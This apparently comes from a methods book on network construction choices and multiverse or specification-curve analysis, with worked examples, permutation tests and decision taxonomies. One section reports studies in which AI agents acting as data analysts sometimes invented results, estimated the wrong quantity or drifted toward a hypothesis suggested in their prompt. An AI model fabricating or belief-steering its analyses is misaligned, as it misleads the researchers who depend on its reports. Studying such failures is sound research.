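Nguyen and colleagues' study of relational databases did change the edges. A relational database stores records in linked tables, such as customers, products and purchases. Nguyen and colleagues treated each row as a node and each link between rows as an edge, averaged the features of nearby rows by a fixed rule, and trained an MLP on the result. Across 12 classification tasks, this model's average AUC came within two points of that of HeteroGNN, a GNN that learns how to combine the different tables.

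Nguyen and colleagues then tried to improve the MLP's predictions with past outcomes, using Correct-and-Smooth. This method first estimates the error in a new prediction from the errors on connected cases with known outcomes, then blends the corrected prediction with those outcomes. It needs a second network that connects each new case to past outcomes. The database does not specify one, so they built it in nine ways. One, for example, joins a product directly to all its own past outcomes, and another arranges those outcomes in a chain from newest to oldest. Others add the outcomes of up to 100 related products, weighted by shared records. As in the hyperbolic projection, a record that connects many products counts for less.

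On the classification tasks, the differences were mostly small, and no construction was best on more than two tasks. Some constructions lowered performance. For example, linking users directly to their own history reduced the AUC for predicting ad clicks by 2.7 points. Adding related cases raised the AUC for predicting clinical trial outcomes by up to 1.7 points. Results were more consistent on tasks that predict a quantity, where the chain of a case's own past outcomes did best on four of seven.

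Two of those seven tasks contain a ranking reversal. The table gives the mean absolute error, so lower is better:

| Model | Item sales | Item lifetime value |
|---|---|---|
| MLP, no past outcomes | 0.060 | 50.99 |
| MLP, own and related outcomes | 0.060 | 50.99 |
| MLP, own outcomes linked directly | 0.049 | 48.03 |
| MLP, own outcomes in a chain | 0.044 | 46.93 |
| HeteroGNN | 0.056 | 50.05 |

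Nguyen and colleagues used the network in the second row for their main comparison, where HeteroGNN beats the simple model on both tasks. On either of the networks that contain only an item's own outcomes, the simple model beats HeteroGNN by margins much larger than the variation between seeds. These two networks also scored better on the validation data, so the reversal does not depend on choosing a network by its test score.

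The reversal may be due more to the information each model receives than to the models themselves. An item's past sales are an obvious predictor of its future sales. The own-history networks give these sales directly to the simple model, while HeteroGNN must infer them from the purchase records. Adding related items seems to have diluted that signal, since on both tasks tuning then selected corrections so weak that they left the error unchanged. A fairer test would give HeteroGNN the past outcomes as well.

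## Which alternative networks test the same claim

Two networks built from the same records contradict each other only if they test the same claim. In Xu's shipping data, well-connected ports appear to trade mostly with each other when the network covers a week, and mostly with minor ports when it covers a year. The finding could be fragile, or both results could be true, each for its own length of time. Which interpretation applies depends on how the analyst views the choices made in building a network. Researchers have treated such choices as attempts to measure a real network, as part of the research question, and as settings to tune for better predictions.

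### A measurement, a question or a setting

On the measurement view, the network exists whether or not anyone records it, and the records are an imperfect measurement of it. Newman (2018), in *Estimating network structure from unreliable measurements*, objects that most studies treat their network data as complete and accurate, although these data contain errors, as in any empirical science. To account for the errors, Newman (2017), in *Network structure from rich but noisy data*, uses a data model, $P(\text{data} \mid A, \theta)$. This is the probability of the records if $A$ is the true network, and $\theta$ stands for other unknowns, such as how often two friends go a week without writing. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible network in light of the records. *Bayesian inference of network structure from unreliable data* (2020) describes how to do this without knowing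 the size of the errors in advance.

Suppose that 10% of the pairs in an office are friends, that friends exchange messages in 80% of weeks, and that other pairs do so in 5%. One pair exchanges messages in the first week but not the second, so only the first week's network links them. Among 10,000 pairs, this pattern would appear in about 160 of the 1,000 pairs of friends and about 428 of the other 9,000 pairs. The probability that the two are friends is therefore 160/588, or 27%. Messages in both weeks would raise it to 97%, and silence in both would lower it to 0.5%. The disagreement between the weeks is evidence about the error, so the analyst doesn't have to decide which week is right.

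This only works if there is a real network to recover. Friendship is plausibly such a network, since two people remain friends even in a week when neither writes. But if an analyst defines a network as linking people who exchange at least five emails a year, complete email records already show who is linked, so there is no further network to recover. Raising the threshold from five to ten changes which ties count without correcting any error.

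The second view starts from that decision. *Revisiting the foundations of network analysis* (2009) argues that using network analysis well depends on choosing a representation that suits the problem. A rumour can pass in a single message, so a study of rumours needs to include every pair of people who exchanged one, while a study of close collaboration needs a higher threshold. The two networks can give different results that are both right, and averaging them would answer neither question.

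De Choudhury and colleagues also expected different ties to matter for different purposes, but they chose which ties to keep by how well they predicted, which comes close to the third view. In much of machine learning, the edge rule is a setting like any other, and the best network is the one that gives the best predictions on validation data. The analyst then uses disagreement between networks to choose among them, rather than treating it as an error or a change of question.

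In the six-person example, the majority rule predicted labels better with a threshold of five messages than with one. Someone who treats messages as a sign of friendship would ask how often people who aren't friends exchange one or two messages. Someone who studies rumours would keep the one-message network and conclude that rumours cross between the groups. Someone who only wants to predict labels would choose the five-message network, then check it on new people.

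A single study may need more than one of these views. An analyst might remove edges that look like recording errors, match the time window to the length of the process under study, and tune the number of neighbours in k-NN. Only the first decision has alternatives that are all attempts to recover the same network.

### Defensible and equivalent specifications

In *Multicurious*, a guide to multiverse analysis for several disciplines, Short, Breznau and colleagues (2026) suggest testing whether a specification is defensible by asking if it could survive peer review as the only one in the paper. They apply the test to whole specifications as well as to single options, because two options can be reasonable separately but not together. For example, a one-week window and a threshold of five messages are each defensible for office emails, but together they might leave most people with no edges.

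Specifications are equivalent if they test the same claim about the same quantity. An analyst can judge whether a specification is defensible on its own, but has to compare at least two to judge whether they are equivalent. Short and colleagues give the example of scoring people on a behavioural task by the proportion of correct responses or by d′, which corrects for a person's tendency to favour one response. Both scores are defensible because both appear in published research, but they are not equivalent because the first measures overall accuracy and the second measures sensitivity.

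*Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis* (Saraceno and Calcagnì, 2026) includes this condition in its mathematics by requiring all specifications to estimate the same target quantity, or at least comparable ones. Otherwise, the distance between two results may reflect a change in what the analyst is estimating rather than uncertainty from how they estimate it.

Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, ask for more than a shared target. They describe three ways in which specifications can fail to be interchangeable:

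| Kind of difference | What differs | Example from a network study |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | How well each option captures the concept | A survey and message counts as measures of friendship |
| Effect | The quantity each option estimates | Contacts in a week and contacts in a year |
| Power or precision | How certain each estimate is | Average weekly contacts from two weeks of records or from fifty |

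Two models can give opposite results and both be correct if they estimate different effects, because they then answer different questions. In *Analytic variability and multiverse analysis*, Poldrack fitted 48 models of the relation between bill length and bill depth in 333 penguins of three species. Most found that longer bills are deeper. All the models that found the opposite ignored species. Longer bills tend to be deeper within each species, but shallower across all the penguins together.

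### Equivalent, non-equivalent and uncertain decisions

Del Giudice and Gangestad sort each decision into one of three types. In a Type E decision, the analyst has good reason to expect the options to be practically equivalent, so all of them belong in the same multiverse. In a Type N decision, the options are not equivalent and some are better justified, so the analyst should drop the weaker ones or examine them separately. In a Type U decision, the analyst cannot tell whether the options are equivalent, or knows they are not but cannot tell which is better, and should explore them separately too.

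They warn against treating every decision as Type E, because mistakes compound across decisions. If a study has five decisions with two options each, and one option is better in each decision, only one of the 32 specifications uses the better option every time.

They simulated data on 300 people in which inflammation had a direct effect of 0.20 on depression. They then combined 19 ways to measure inflammation from four blood markers, 16 sets of control variables and four rules for outliers, for a total of 1,216 specifications. The median effect was 0.01, and only 27% of the effects were statistically significant. An analyst who took the median as a robust estimate would have concluded that inflammation has no effect on depression.

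Much of the error came from controlling for fatigue, which both inflammation and depression caused in the simulated data. Among equally tired people, those with little inflammation are more likely to be depressed, because something else must account for their fatigue. Controlling for fatigue therefore tended to make the effect look negative.

Del Giudice and Gangestad then examined each decision. They kept two combined measures of inflammation, three outlier rules and one set of basic controls. They assumed that a real analyst would not know whether fatigue was a cause or a consequence of depression, so they treated its inclusion as a Type U decision and built two multiverses of six specifications each, one with fatigue and one without. Together, these contained only about 1% of the original 1,216 specifications. Results were similar within each multiverse but differed between the two, so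 the remaining disagreement depended on fatigue's relationship to depression, which more evidence could clarify.

Short and colleagues agree with the distinction but make the step optional. They would first list every decision and its options, rule out combinations nobody could defend, and record the reasons. Whether to prune further depends on the aim. A study of why published findings disagree should keep all defensible specifications, because differences in what researchers measured may explain the disagreement. A study of whether a particular effect is robust should keep only the equivalent ones. In both cases, they recommend registering the list and the reasoning before running the analysis.

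They also allow analysts to judge equivalence from the data, by checking whether specifications give similar enough values on a chosen criterion. Reliability is a reasonable criterion, but using the finding itself makes the test circular, because the analyst keeps only the specifications that agree and then reports their agreement as a result.

Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman, in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, doubt that the types will settle much in practice. They expect Type U decisions to be common in social science, where researchers are often unsure what causes what. They also worry that, without preregistration, researchers could decide whether to call options equivalent based on which results they like. Even honest researchers may each build a different multiverse.

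A recent dispute in political science supports this. Ganslmeier and Vlandas estimated billions of models and found that many well-studied effects changed sign. Auspurg replied with rules for which models are justified, and only 1,152 of the 92,160 specifications in one of Ganslmeier and Vlandas's applications met them. The two answered that "what counts as justified is itself heavily contested". Okubo (2026), in *A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls*, thinks both sides are partly right. Analysts can write down rules about samples and estimators, but they have to make a claim about the world to say whether a control variable is a cause or a consequence.

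Okubo proposes stating the rival causal assumptions openly and running a separate multiverse under each. When all the specifications for union members' wages were pooled, about one in five showed a negative union premium, and the result failed a conventional test of robustness. When they were run separately, the premium was positive and significant under each of six sets of assumptions about jobs and industries. A seventh set allowed no estimate, so the conclusion that the premium is positive holds only if that set is wrong.

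### Windows, friendships and isolated nodes

The types are harder to apply to networks, because one construction choice can change several things at once.

If an infection spreading through a workplace keeps people infectious for about a week, a weekly network contains the contacts through which one person could infect others. A yearly network adds many contacts that came too early or too late to spread the infection. The two windows are not equivalent, and knowledge of the disease favours the weekly one, so this is a Type N decision. If nobody knows how long people are infectious, the decision becomes Type U, and the analyst should report each window separately. Whether weeks start on Monday or Wednesday is closer to Type E, at least for averages over many weeks, although the starting day can determine whether a particular path appears in the network.

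A yearly network measures a different quantity from a weekly one. Someone who meets ten new people every week has 10 contacts in a weekly network and 520 in a yearly one, while someone who meets the same ten people every week has 10 in both. To measure weekly contact more precisely, an analyst should use the whole year's data by building 52 weekly networks and averaging the results.

For friendship and message ties, the classification depends on the claim. If the claim is about friendship, messages are probably a poor stand-in for it in an office, where people write to colleagues they dislike and talk to friends in person. An analyst could survey part of the office to find out which message threshold matches friendship best. Without such a check, the choice between thresholds is Type U. If the claim is about how news travels by email, even a perfectly measured friendship network would be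 the wrong one, because it would leave out many of the ties that carry the news.

Deleting isolated nodes, which have no edges, can raise a model's score, and this problem is easier to miss. Analysts often delete these nodes because they have no neighbours for a GNN to learn from. Suppose the threshold in the six-person data rises to eight messages. Only the edges 1–2 and 4–5 remain, so persons 3 and 6 are isolated. The majority rule labels the other four correctly. It scores 4 out of 4 if the analyst deletes the isolated nodes, but 4 out of 6 if the analyst keeps them and counts them as failures. With a threshold of five, it scored 6 out of 6.

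The stricter threshold has changed the population from everyone in the data to everyone with a strong tie. This also affects the feature-only baseline, which got four of the six people right but could get two, three or four of the remaining four right, depending on which two the analyst deleted. Real filters can have much larger effects, as when a global threshold left most US airports with no routes. To keep the specifications equivalent, the analyst should fix the set of nodes first, score every specification on it, and decide in advance how to make predictions for isolated nodes, for example from their features alone.

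### Who draws up the list

The researchers who ran a study usually choose which alternatives to test. They know the data best, but they can leave out options that would embarrass them. An outsider can draw up the list instead. According to Rohrer and colleagues, the paper that introduced the term multiverse analysis, which Gelman co-wrote, reanalysed a study of fertility and political attitudes and took its options partly from choices the original researchers had made in their other papers. A list tailored to one team suits a critique of that team, but it is a weak basis for a general conclusion.

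Short and colleagues also discuss systematic reviews of the literature. A review can collect far more options than one author would think of, but those options reflect what is fashionable or easy to publish, and a popular option can still be wrong for a particular dataset.

Many-analyst studies give the same data to many teams instead of working from a list of alternatives. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020) sent a brain-imaging dataset to research teams and asked them to test nine hypotheses with their usual methods. Poldrack, who took part in the study, reports that 70 teams returned results. For five of the hypotheses, between 20% and 40% of the teams reported a positive result, so at least 20% of the teams were wrong on each of the five, whichever answer was right.

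Each team submits only the analysis it prefers, so the results show which analyses experts would choose. They leave out defensible analyses that no team chose, and they can combine answers to different questions. In another study, 29 teams tested whether soccer referees give more red cards to players with darker skin; 20 found significant evidence of it and nine did not. Rohrer and colleagues cite a reanalysis by Auspurg and Brüderl in which the results varied much less once it included only analyses that plausibly estimated the same quantity.

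### AI agents as analysts

Many-analyst studies also take a lot of labor. One in finance involved 343 researchers and took the equivalent of about 27 years of work. Three studies from 2026 used AI agents instead of human researchers.

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, had agents built on four language models analyze the soccer data, a trial of AI assistance for programmers, and a US election survey. They specified in advance which quantity to estimate, which removes one source of false disagreement. They also varied the instructions, from a prompt that called the hypothesis implausible to one that encouraged the agent to search for support. The agents completed 4,946 runs. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis differed between those two prompts by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset.

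An AI auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, rejected a third of the runs for faults such as invented results or the wrong quantity. It rejected 21% of runs with the sceptical prompt and 57% of runs with the prompt that most encouraged a search. Excluding the rejected runs narrowed the gap between prompts but did not close it. The auditor was also one of the four analysts, and its own runs were rejected least often (18%), so the comparison between models may be biased. All four models date from 2025, and newer ones may make fewer such errors.

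Telling an agent only that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible had a modest effect in this study, but Miao and colleagues found that a stated belief alone could make agents' results diverge. This may be because each of their agents fitted 100 models and then chose one, which gave a belief many more chances to influence the result.

Miao and colleagues also pooled the specifications their agents had tried on one question, whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. They started with more than 6,000, of which 4,392 passed quality control and an AI review. About 80% of the specifications reported by human teams used methods that also appeared among the agents' specifications. Of the estimates, 71% were negative and most of the rest were positive.

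The choice of immigration measure mattered most. Specifications that used the number of immigrants living in a country leaned strongly towards negative effects, while those that used the number arriving leaned towards positive ones. These are arguably different quantities, since voters may react differently to new arrivals and long-settled immigrants. The AI review looked for major methodological errors, so it tested whether each specification was defensible but not whether it was equivalent to the others. Some of the spread may therefore arise because the specifications answer different questions. This can't explain all of it, because agents with opposing beliefs still diverged when Miao and colleagues fixed the quantity in advance.

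*When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) found that AI agents used a narrower range of methods than people. Following the design of the finance study, Gao and Xiao gave 150 Claude agents six hypotheses about trading in a stock market fund. All 150 fitted a trend line by ordinary regression. None calculated relative changes, whereas 58% of the human teams did, although the wording of the instructions may have discouraged the agents from doing so. The agents' choices also depended on the model. To measure market efficiency, 87% of the agents running one Claude model used autocorrelation, while every agent running the other used variance ratios. More copies of the same model would therefore add few new options.

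Here too, some of the disagreement arose because the agents were answering different questions. Agents that measured trading volume in dollars found that it rose by 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found that it fell by 4.6% a year. Both can be true if share prices rose.

Gao and Xiao then switched to a design in which one agent lists the options for a published paper and another judges them before anyone has seen a result. For ten papers from a management journal, the first agent proposed 1,857 options, far more per paper than a typical robustness section contains. The second rated 952 of them valid, 624 (about a third) questionable and 281 (about 15%) invalid. The ten assessments cost $553 in total.

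These ratings are judgments, and another model may produce different ones. When Gao and Xiao repeated the process with a model from a second company, the two models' ratings matched on 66% of the options common to both. They matched on 74% of the options about estimation methods but only 60% of those about what to measure and on whom. None of the three studies built a network, but edge rules, time windows and the treatment of isolated nodes are all decisions about what to measure and on whom, so an AI's ratings of them probably deserve less trust than its ratings of estimation choices such as standard errors.

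Omitting a valid option can do as much harm as including an invalid one. For one paper, every specification from the first model controlled for trends that had begun before the event under study, and the published conclusion held in 10% of them. The second model never proposed that control, and the conclusion held in 46% of its specifications. Gao and Xiao recommend combining the lists of options from several models.

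## How multiverse analysis and specification curves work

After deciding which alternatives test the same claim, the analyst runs the study under all of them. Economists have done this with control variables since the 1980s, using a method called extreme bounds analysis. In its strictest version, they accept a relationship only if it is statistically significant under every combination of controls.

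The 2016 reanalysis of the fertility study introduced the term multiverse analysis. It varied the steps that turn questionnaire answers into a dataset, such as which days count as fertile, and kept the statistical model the same. It reported histograms and grids of p-values, with no overall test. *Specification Curve* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2015) proposed a method that also covers decisions about the model, plots all the results in order of size, and tests them together. FORRT's glossary entry *Specification Curve Analysis* likewise distinguishes the two methods by their graphs and their use of statistical tests. In practice they overlap, and Short and colleagues recommend "multiverse analysis" as the general term for both.

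### From a list of decisions to a set of results

The analyst first fixes the claim and the number to track, such as an effect size or a model's lead over a baseline, then lists every decision and the defensible options for each. Simonsohn and colleagues did this for a study claiming that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people because people take them less seriously. They identified five main decisions: which storms to include, how to measure a name's femininity, which control variables to use, which kind of regression to run, and whether the effect should depend on the storm's severity. Combining the options produced 1,728 specifications.

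They left out redundant options. For example, an analyst might take the logarithm of *x* + 1 or of *x* + 1.1, but including both would count nearly the same analysis twice. Thresholds can be redundant too. In the six-person message data, no pair exchanged three, four or five messages, so thresholds of three, four, five and six all give the same network, and only one of them belongs on the list.

Some combinations of reasonable options are incoherent. The disparity filter compares edge weights, so it cannot follow a step that discards them. For one of its two datasets, the 2016 reanalysis began with 180 combinations and dropped 60 that used two different estimates of the same woman's cycle length. Short and colleagues add that the order of the steps can matter, so each defensible order is a separate specification.

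The number of specifications grows quickly as decisions are added. Five decisions with four options each make 1,024 specifications, and running each with ten random seeds means training 10,240 models. If that is too many, the analyst can run a random sample of the specifications. A sample of 1,000 estimates the share that support a claim to within about three percentage points, even if there are millions of specifications in total. Sampling is less reliable for finding rare exceptions. If one in 1,000 specifications reverses the finding, a sample of 1,000 has about a 37% chance of including none of these.

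Linde, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Making Uncertainty Visible*, suggest another way to reduce computation for models that take a lot of it: vary only the most important decisions. They want analysts to register these decisions in advance, since choosing which ones are important gives analysts another chance to influence the result. The main software for running and plotting the specifications includes specr and multiverse for R; Boba, which works with any programming language; and Comet, a Python toolbox for brain networks that change over time.

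Some specifications will fail to run, and the analyst should report them. Linde and colleagues reran a study that found that news outlets cover China more in countries that trade more with it. All the estimates they obtained from 144 specifications were positive, as in the original. But some models did not finish, and all of these used the original study's regression type, minimum number of keyword matches and minimum number of articles. Leaving them out without comment would therefore have removed some of the specifications closest to the published one. When Linde and colleagues tried each specification ten times, every one succeeded at least five times, so the failures were partly due to chance.

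Failures in network studies may be less random. If a strict threshold breaks a network into disconnected pieces, the average path length between nodes is undefined. An analyst who drops those cases keeps results only for networks that stayed connected.

### The six-person example as a multiverse

The six-person data can now serve as a small but complete multiverse. One decision is the threshold, with options of one, two or five messages. The other is whether each neighbour gets one vote or a vote in proportion to the number of messages. Counting a tied vote as an error, the majority rule gets this many of the six people right:

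| Threshold | Unweighted votes | Weighted votes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 message | 2 | 6 |
| 2 messages | 3 | 6 |
| 5 messages | 6 | 6 |

Raising the threshold from one to two removes person 3's edges to persons 4 and 6, so the rule now gets person 3 right. Person 1 still has two neighbours from the other group and one from their own. Persons 4 and 6 each have one neighbour from each group, so their votes tie. With weighted votes, person 1 gets eight votes for A and four for B. Everyone exchanges more messages within their own group than with the other group, so weighted votes give the right answer at every threshold.

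The threshold therefore matters only when votes are unweighted. An analyst who changes one decision at a time could miss this. If they start with weighted votes and a threshold of five, they still get six right after changing either decision alone, and the score falls only if they change both.

The feature-only baseline gets four right whatever the edges are, so the network rule beats it in four of the six specifications and loses in two. That count also depends on how the analyst scores ties. If each tie earns half credit, the unweighted rule scores four at a threshold of two, which matches the baseline instead of losing to it. Including the tie rule as a third decision would double the specifications to 12 but add only one new result, because no other specification has a tie.

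### Reading a specification curve

A specification curve shows the results in order of size, with marks underneath for the options behind each one. For the six-person data it looks like this:

| Specification | a | b | c | d | e | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **People right** | **2** | **3** | **6** | **6** | **6** | **6** |
| Threshold 1 | ● | | | ● | | |
| Threshold 2 | | ● | | | ● | |
| Threshold 5 | | | ● | | | ● |
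| Unweighted votes | ● | ● | ● | | | |
| Weighted votes | | | | ● | ● | ● |

A reader can find which decisions matter by looking for options whose marks gather at one end. Both specifications with a loss to the baseline use unweighted votes. Thresholds of one and two each appear at both ends, so neither is enough to cause a loss by itself. The horizontal position is only a rank, so a smooth slope does not mean that a choice changes gradually. A published curve usually also has a confidence interval around each result, which shows the uncertainty within that specification. The rise from left to right shows how results differ between specifications.

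In the hurricane study, the estimated effect of a feminine name ranged from about one fewer death to 12 more deaths. Of the 1,728 estimates, 1,704 were positive but only 37 were statistically significant. The marks showed that negative estimates required an unusual combination of options, such as ordinary regression with the logarithm of damage and no control for year.

Four letters to the journal had proposed other analyses in which the effect disappeared, and their authors disagreed with the original researchers about which storms and control variables to include. Simonsohn and colleagues used the curve to show that nobody had to settle those disagreements, because even with the original storms and the original treatment of damage, changing almost any other decision made the effect non-significant. Across all the specifications, 37 gave a significant effect and nearly 1,700 did not.

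A large specification curve can mislead readers when the plot shows only some of the specifications. The hurricane plot has room for only 300 points: the 50 lowest estimates, the 50 highest and 200 random ones from the rest. The extremes therefore make up a third of the points but only 6% of the specifications. Short and colleagues also note that a curve does not easily show differences in the order of steps.

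Some researchers condense the curve into one number. The robustness ratio, as Okubo calculates it, is

$$R = \frac{\bar{b}}{\sqrt{\overline{SE^2} + SD^2}}$$

where $\bar{b}$ is the mean estimate, $\overline{SE^2}$ is the average squared standard error, and $SD$ is the standard deviation of the estimates across specifications. A ratio of at least 2 conventionally counts as robust. Okubo's pooled results for union wages fell short, with a ratio of 1.05, even though the separate multiverses agreed on a positive premium. A low ratio can therefore come from pooling specifications that rest on different causal assumptions.

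### Testing the whole curve at once

Specifications that share the same data tend to agree even when there is no real effect, because a chance pattern in the data affects all of them. The joint test measures how much agreement chance alone would produce. The analyst rebuilds the data as if there were no effect, reruns every specification, and repeats this many times. The analyst then checks whether the real curve is more extreme than the curves from the rebuilt data.

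Simonsohn and colleagues shuffled the hurricanes' names among the storms 500 times. Shuffling breaks any link between names and deaths but leaves everything else about the storms unchanged. They ran all 1,728 specifications on each shuffled dataset. In 425 of the 500 datasets, at least 37 specifications were significant, so the 37 in the real data are no evidence of an effect (*p* = 0.85).

They applied the same test to an experiment in which researchers answered job advertisements with fictitious résumés. It had reported that applicants with distinctively Black names got fewer calls from employers, and that a better résumé helped them less. The table gives three statistics for each finding, with the p-value of each in brackets:

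| Finding | Median effect | Share with the predicted sign | Share also significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feminine hurricane names, more deaths | 1.63 deaths (0.459) | 1,704 of 1,728 (0.156) | 37 of 1,728 (0.850) |
| Black names, fewer calls | 3.1 points (< 0.002) | 90 of 90 (0.125) | 85 of 90 (< 0.002) |
| Black names, less benefit from a better résumé | 2.0 points (0.030) | 79 of 90 (0.13) | 13 of 90 (0.162) |

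Simonsohn and colleagues call the finding about calls robust, the one about résumé quality weak, and the one about hurricanes not robust at all.

In all 90 specifications, Black names got fewer calls, but the p-value for that agreement is 0.125. Exact ties count as half, so all 90 specifications also gave the same sign in about a quarter of the shuffled datasets. Agreement on the sign is weak evidence when the specifications are so similar. The published version of the method replaces this statistic with the average *z*-value, which also reflects the strength of each result.

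The joint test can also correct for some faults in the individual analyses. In a simulation in the 2020 published version of *Specification curve analysis*, Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson applied a count regression to data that violated its assumptions and contained no real effect. Each of five specifications gave a false positive more than 40% of the time. The joint test did so only about 5% of the time, because the same faulty regressions were also run on the rebuilt data.

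Shuffling requires exchangeability, which here means that any storm could have received any name. Simonsohn and colleagues treat the hurricane names as meeting this condition. But they note in their supplement that all names before 1979 were of one gender, so some names on the list were not available for a storm in 1960. Shuffling separately within each period would fit the naming rules better.

When the key variable $x$ was not randomly assigned, analysts need another way to remove its effect. For each specification, they can subtract the estimated effect of $x$ from the outcome, which gives $y^* = y - \hat{b}x$. They then sample with replacement from the adjusted data and rerun the specifications. R-universe's *Inference with specification curve analysis*, a tutorial for specr, demonstrates this and suggests at least 1,000 samples instead of the original 500. specr's developers had held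 off adding the test because they feared it would be misused, and they still have that concern. If some specifications estimate a different quantity, a joint p-value for all of them has no clear meaning.

### Why shuffling can fail on a network

Two people who work together may share a manager, a task and many contacts, so their records are not independent. This makes it easy to shuffle network data incorrectly.

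Suppose the claim is that people with the same label exchange more messages. The six people form 15 pairs. Six of these pairs share a label, and those six exchanged 30 of the 36 messages. An analyst might treat the pairs as separate observations and shuffle the "same label" marks among them. There are 5,005 ways to place six marks on 15 pairs, and in 55 of them the marked pairs exchanged at least 30 messages. That gives *p* = 0.011, which appears to be strong evidence for the claim.

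But most of those arrangements are impossible. A shuffle might mark persons 1 and 2 as having the same label, and persons 2 and 3, but not persons 1 and 3. The quadratic assignment procedure (QAP) avoids this by shuffling people instead of pairs. It puts the "same label" marks in a table with a row and a column for each person, then reorders the rows and columns in the same way. If person 1 takes person 4's place, all of person 1's marks move too.

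There are 20 ways to assign three A's and three B's to six people. In two of these arrangements, the real one and the one that swaps A and B, at least 30 messages fall within groups. The p-value is therefore 2/20, or 0.10, about nine times higher than before. No result from these six people could be significant at the 0.05 level with this test, because swapping the labels always gives a second arrangement that is just as extreme.

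The same approach works for a whole multiverse. The analyst shuffles the labels among people once, runs every specification with those labels, and repeats with a new shuffle. For the grid of six specifications, this again gives *p* = 0.10, because no other arrangement has as high an average score. Shuffling the labels tests whether they are related to the network at all. To test whether the edges add anything to the features, the analyst should keep each person's features and label together and move them to random positions in the network. The feature-only baseline's score then stays the same, as it did with shuffled edges.

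QAP still assumes that people are interchangeable if there is no effect. That assumption fails in an office where managers write to everyone, so the analyst may have to shuffle managers and other staff separately. Control variables cause another problem, because shuffling one table breaks its link with the controls as well as with the outcome. Some versions of QAP therefore remove the part of a variable that the controls explain, then shuffle what is left.

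QAP also doesn't help when the claim relates two attributes that both cluster in the network. Suppose job satisfaction and the use of some software each spread within teams for unrelated reasons. With only a few teams, the two can easily match by chance. Shuffling people breaks up the clusters, so the shuffled data will rarely match as well, and the test will give too many false positives. Computing time is a further limit for GNNs. A joint test with 1,000 specifications and 500 shuffles requires 500,000 training runs, even with a single seed.

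### Dividing the variation among decisions

The marks below a specification curve give a rough idea of which decisions matter. Variance decomposition estimates how much each one matters by dividing the variance of the results among the decisions and their combinations.

In the six-person grid, the average score is 4.83 and the variance is 2.81. Scores average 3.67 with unweighted votes and 6 with weighted votes, each 1.17 from the overall average. Squaring that difference gives the variance due to voting, 1.36, which is just under half of the total. Scores for the three thresholds average 4, 4.5 and 6, so by the same method the threshold accounts for about a quarter of the variance. The remaining quarter comes from the combination of the two decisions, since the threshold matters only for unweighted votes.

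These shares depend on the list of options. Without the threshold of five, voting would account for 96% of the variance, even though the voting rule is the same. A decision can also have a large share without affecting the conclusion. For example, a model that scores between 0.80 and 0.90 depending on the decision still beats a baseline that scores 0.70.

The package specr fits a multilevel model that groups the results by each decision. According to *Compute intraclass correlation coefficient*, the model estimates the share of variance that each decision accounts for. In one worked example, 89.8% of the variance came from the choice of outcome variable and only 0.2% from the choice of control variables. An analyst should check whether the outcome variables measure the same thing before calling such a result fragile. If the model includes only the separate decisions, any effect of their combinations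 is counted in the remainder, which was 4.6% in this example.

Functional ANOVA also measures how much combinations of choices matter. *Hyperparameter Importance Across Datasets* (2017) uses it to find which settings of a learning algorithm matter most. It fits a random forest that predicts the score from the settings, then divides the variance of the predictions among single settings and sets of settings, so that the shares add up to one. But as *Pinpointing Pivot Points* (2026) warns, these shares describe the fitted model, which may have missed a pattern in the results. An analyst who has run every specification in a full grid can avoid this problem by calculating the shares directly from the results, as in the six-person example.

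Okubo instead groups the specifications by the causal assumptions that justify them. The total variance in the results splits into the variance within each group and the variance between the group averages. If most of the variance is between groups, the results may disagree mainly because researchers have not settled what causes what. The split also depends on which assumptions the analyst includes and how much weight each one gets.

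### How many decisions must change

A reader may also want to know how close a particular published analysis is to a different conclusion. Dang, Pham and Nguyen (2026), in *Minimum Specification Perturbation*, measure this by the fewest decisions that must change before the claim loses support. The claim loses support when the confidence interval includes zero or lies entirely on the opposite side of it. They illustrate the idea with an invented positive effect and two decisions:

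| Specification | Control variables | Estimator | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported analysis | Basic | Regression | 100 to 600 |
| Change the controls | Full | Regression | −40 to 200 |
| Change the estimator | Basic | Weighting | 80 to 500 |
| Change both | Full | Weighting | −300 to −30 |

Changing the controls alone brings zero into the interval, so the distance to losing support is one. A significant effect in the opposite direction requires both changes, so the distance to a reversal is two. Dang and colleagues report both numbers because an analysis can jump from a positive interval to a negative one even if no specification has an interval that includes zero.

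The six-person grid has no confidence intervals, but the same count works if "support" means beating the feature-only baseline. With a threshold of five and unweighted votes, changing the threshold alone can make the network lose to the baseline, so the distance is one. With the same threshold and weighted votes, both decisions have to change, so the distance is two. Both analyses belong to the same multiverse, in which four of six specifications favour the network, but the unweighted one is closer to failing.

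Dang and colleagues applied the measure to data on a US job-training programme, comparing its participants with workers from a national survey. Eight of 12 specifications supported the claim that the programme lowered earnings. The starting analysis estimated a loss of $3,807, but a fuller set of control variables changed this to a gain of $879, with an interval that included zero. They caution that the change may be a correction rather than a sign of fragility, since the fuller controls may be better. A randomized experiment with the same programme also pointed to a gain, which supports that reading.

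The distance also depends on which options the analyst declares. With the original 12 specifications, three decisions had to change before the programme showed a significant gain. When Dang and colleagues expanded the set to 54, changing one was enough. Adding valid options can shorten a distance but never lengthen it, so a reported distance of one will stay at one, while a larger distance may be due to the analyst declaring few options. An interval can also include zero just because it is wide, as it often is in a small network. A short distance is therefore a reason to look more closely at the decision involved.

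Dang and colleagues did so for the randomized data, where the starting analysis estimated a gain of $1,610. Switching to matching, which compares each participant with the most similar non-participant, reduced the estimate to $374, with an interval that included zero. But 108 of the 185 participants had several equally similar matches, and the software used only the first one listed. As a result, it relied on 59 of the 260 non-participants and gave 46% of the weight to five of them. Sharing the weight equally among tied matches raised the estimate to $1,785, with an interval above zero. The estimate therefore depended on how ties were handled, a decision that was not on the original list. Building a *k*-nearest-neighbour network involves the same hidden decision whenever several items are equally close and the software keeps only some of them.

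## Multiverse analyses of brain, classroom and symptom networks

Analysts make many decisions when they build a network from a brain scan, so brain imaging is a natural place to vary whole pipelines instead of single choices. Researchers have also run multiverse analyses on networks of children's friendships and of psychiatric symptoms, built from surveys and diaries.

### From a brain scan to a network

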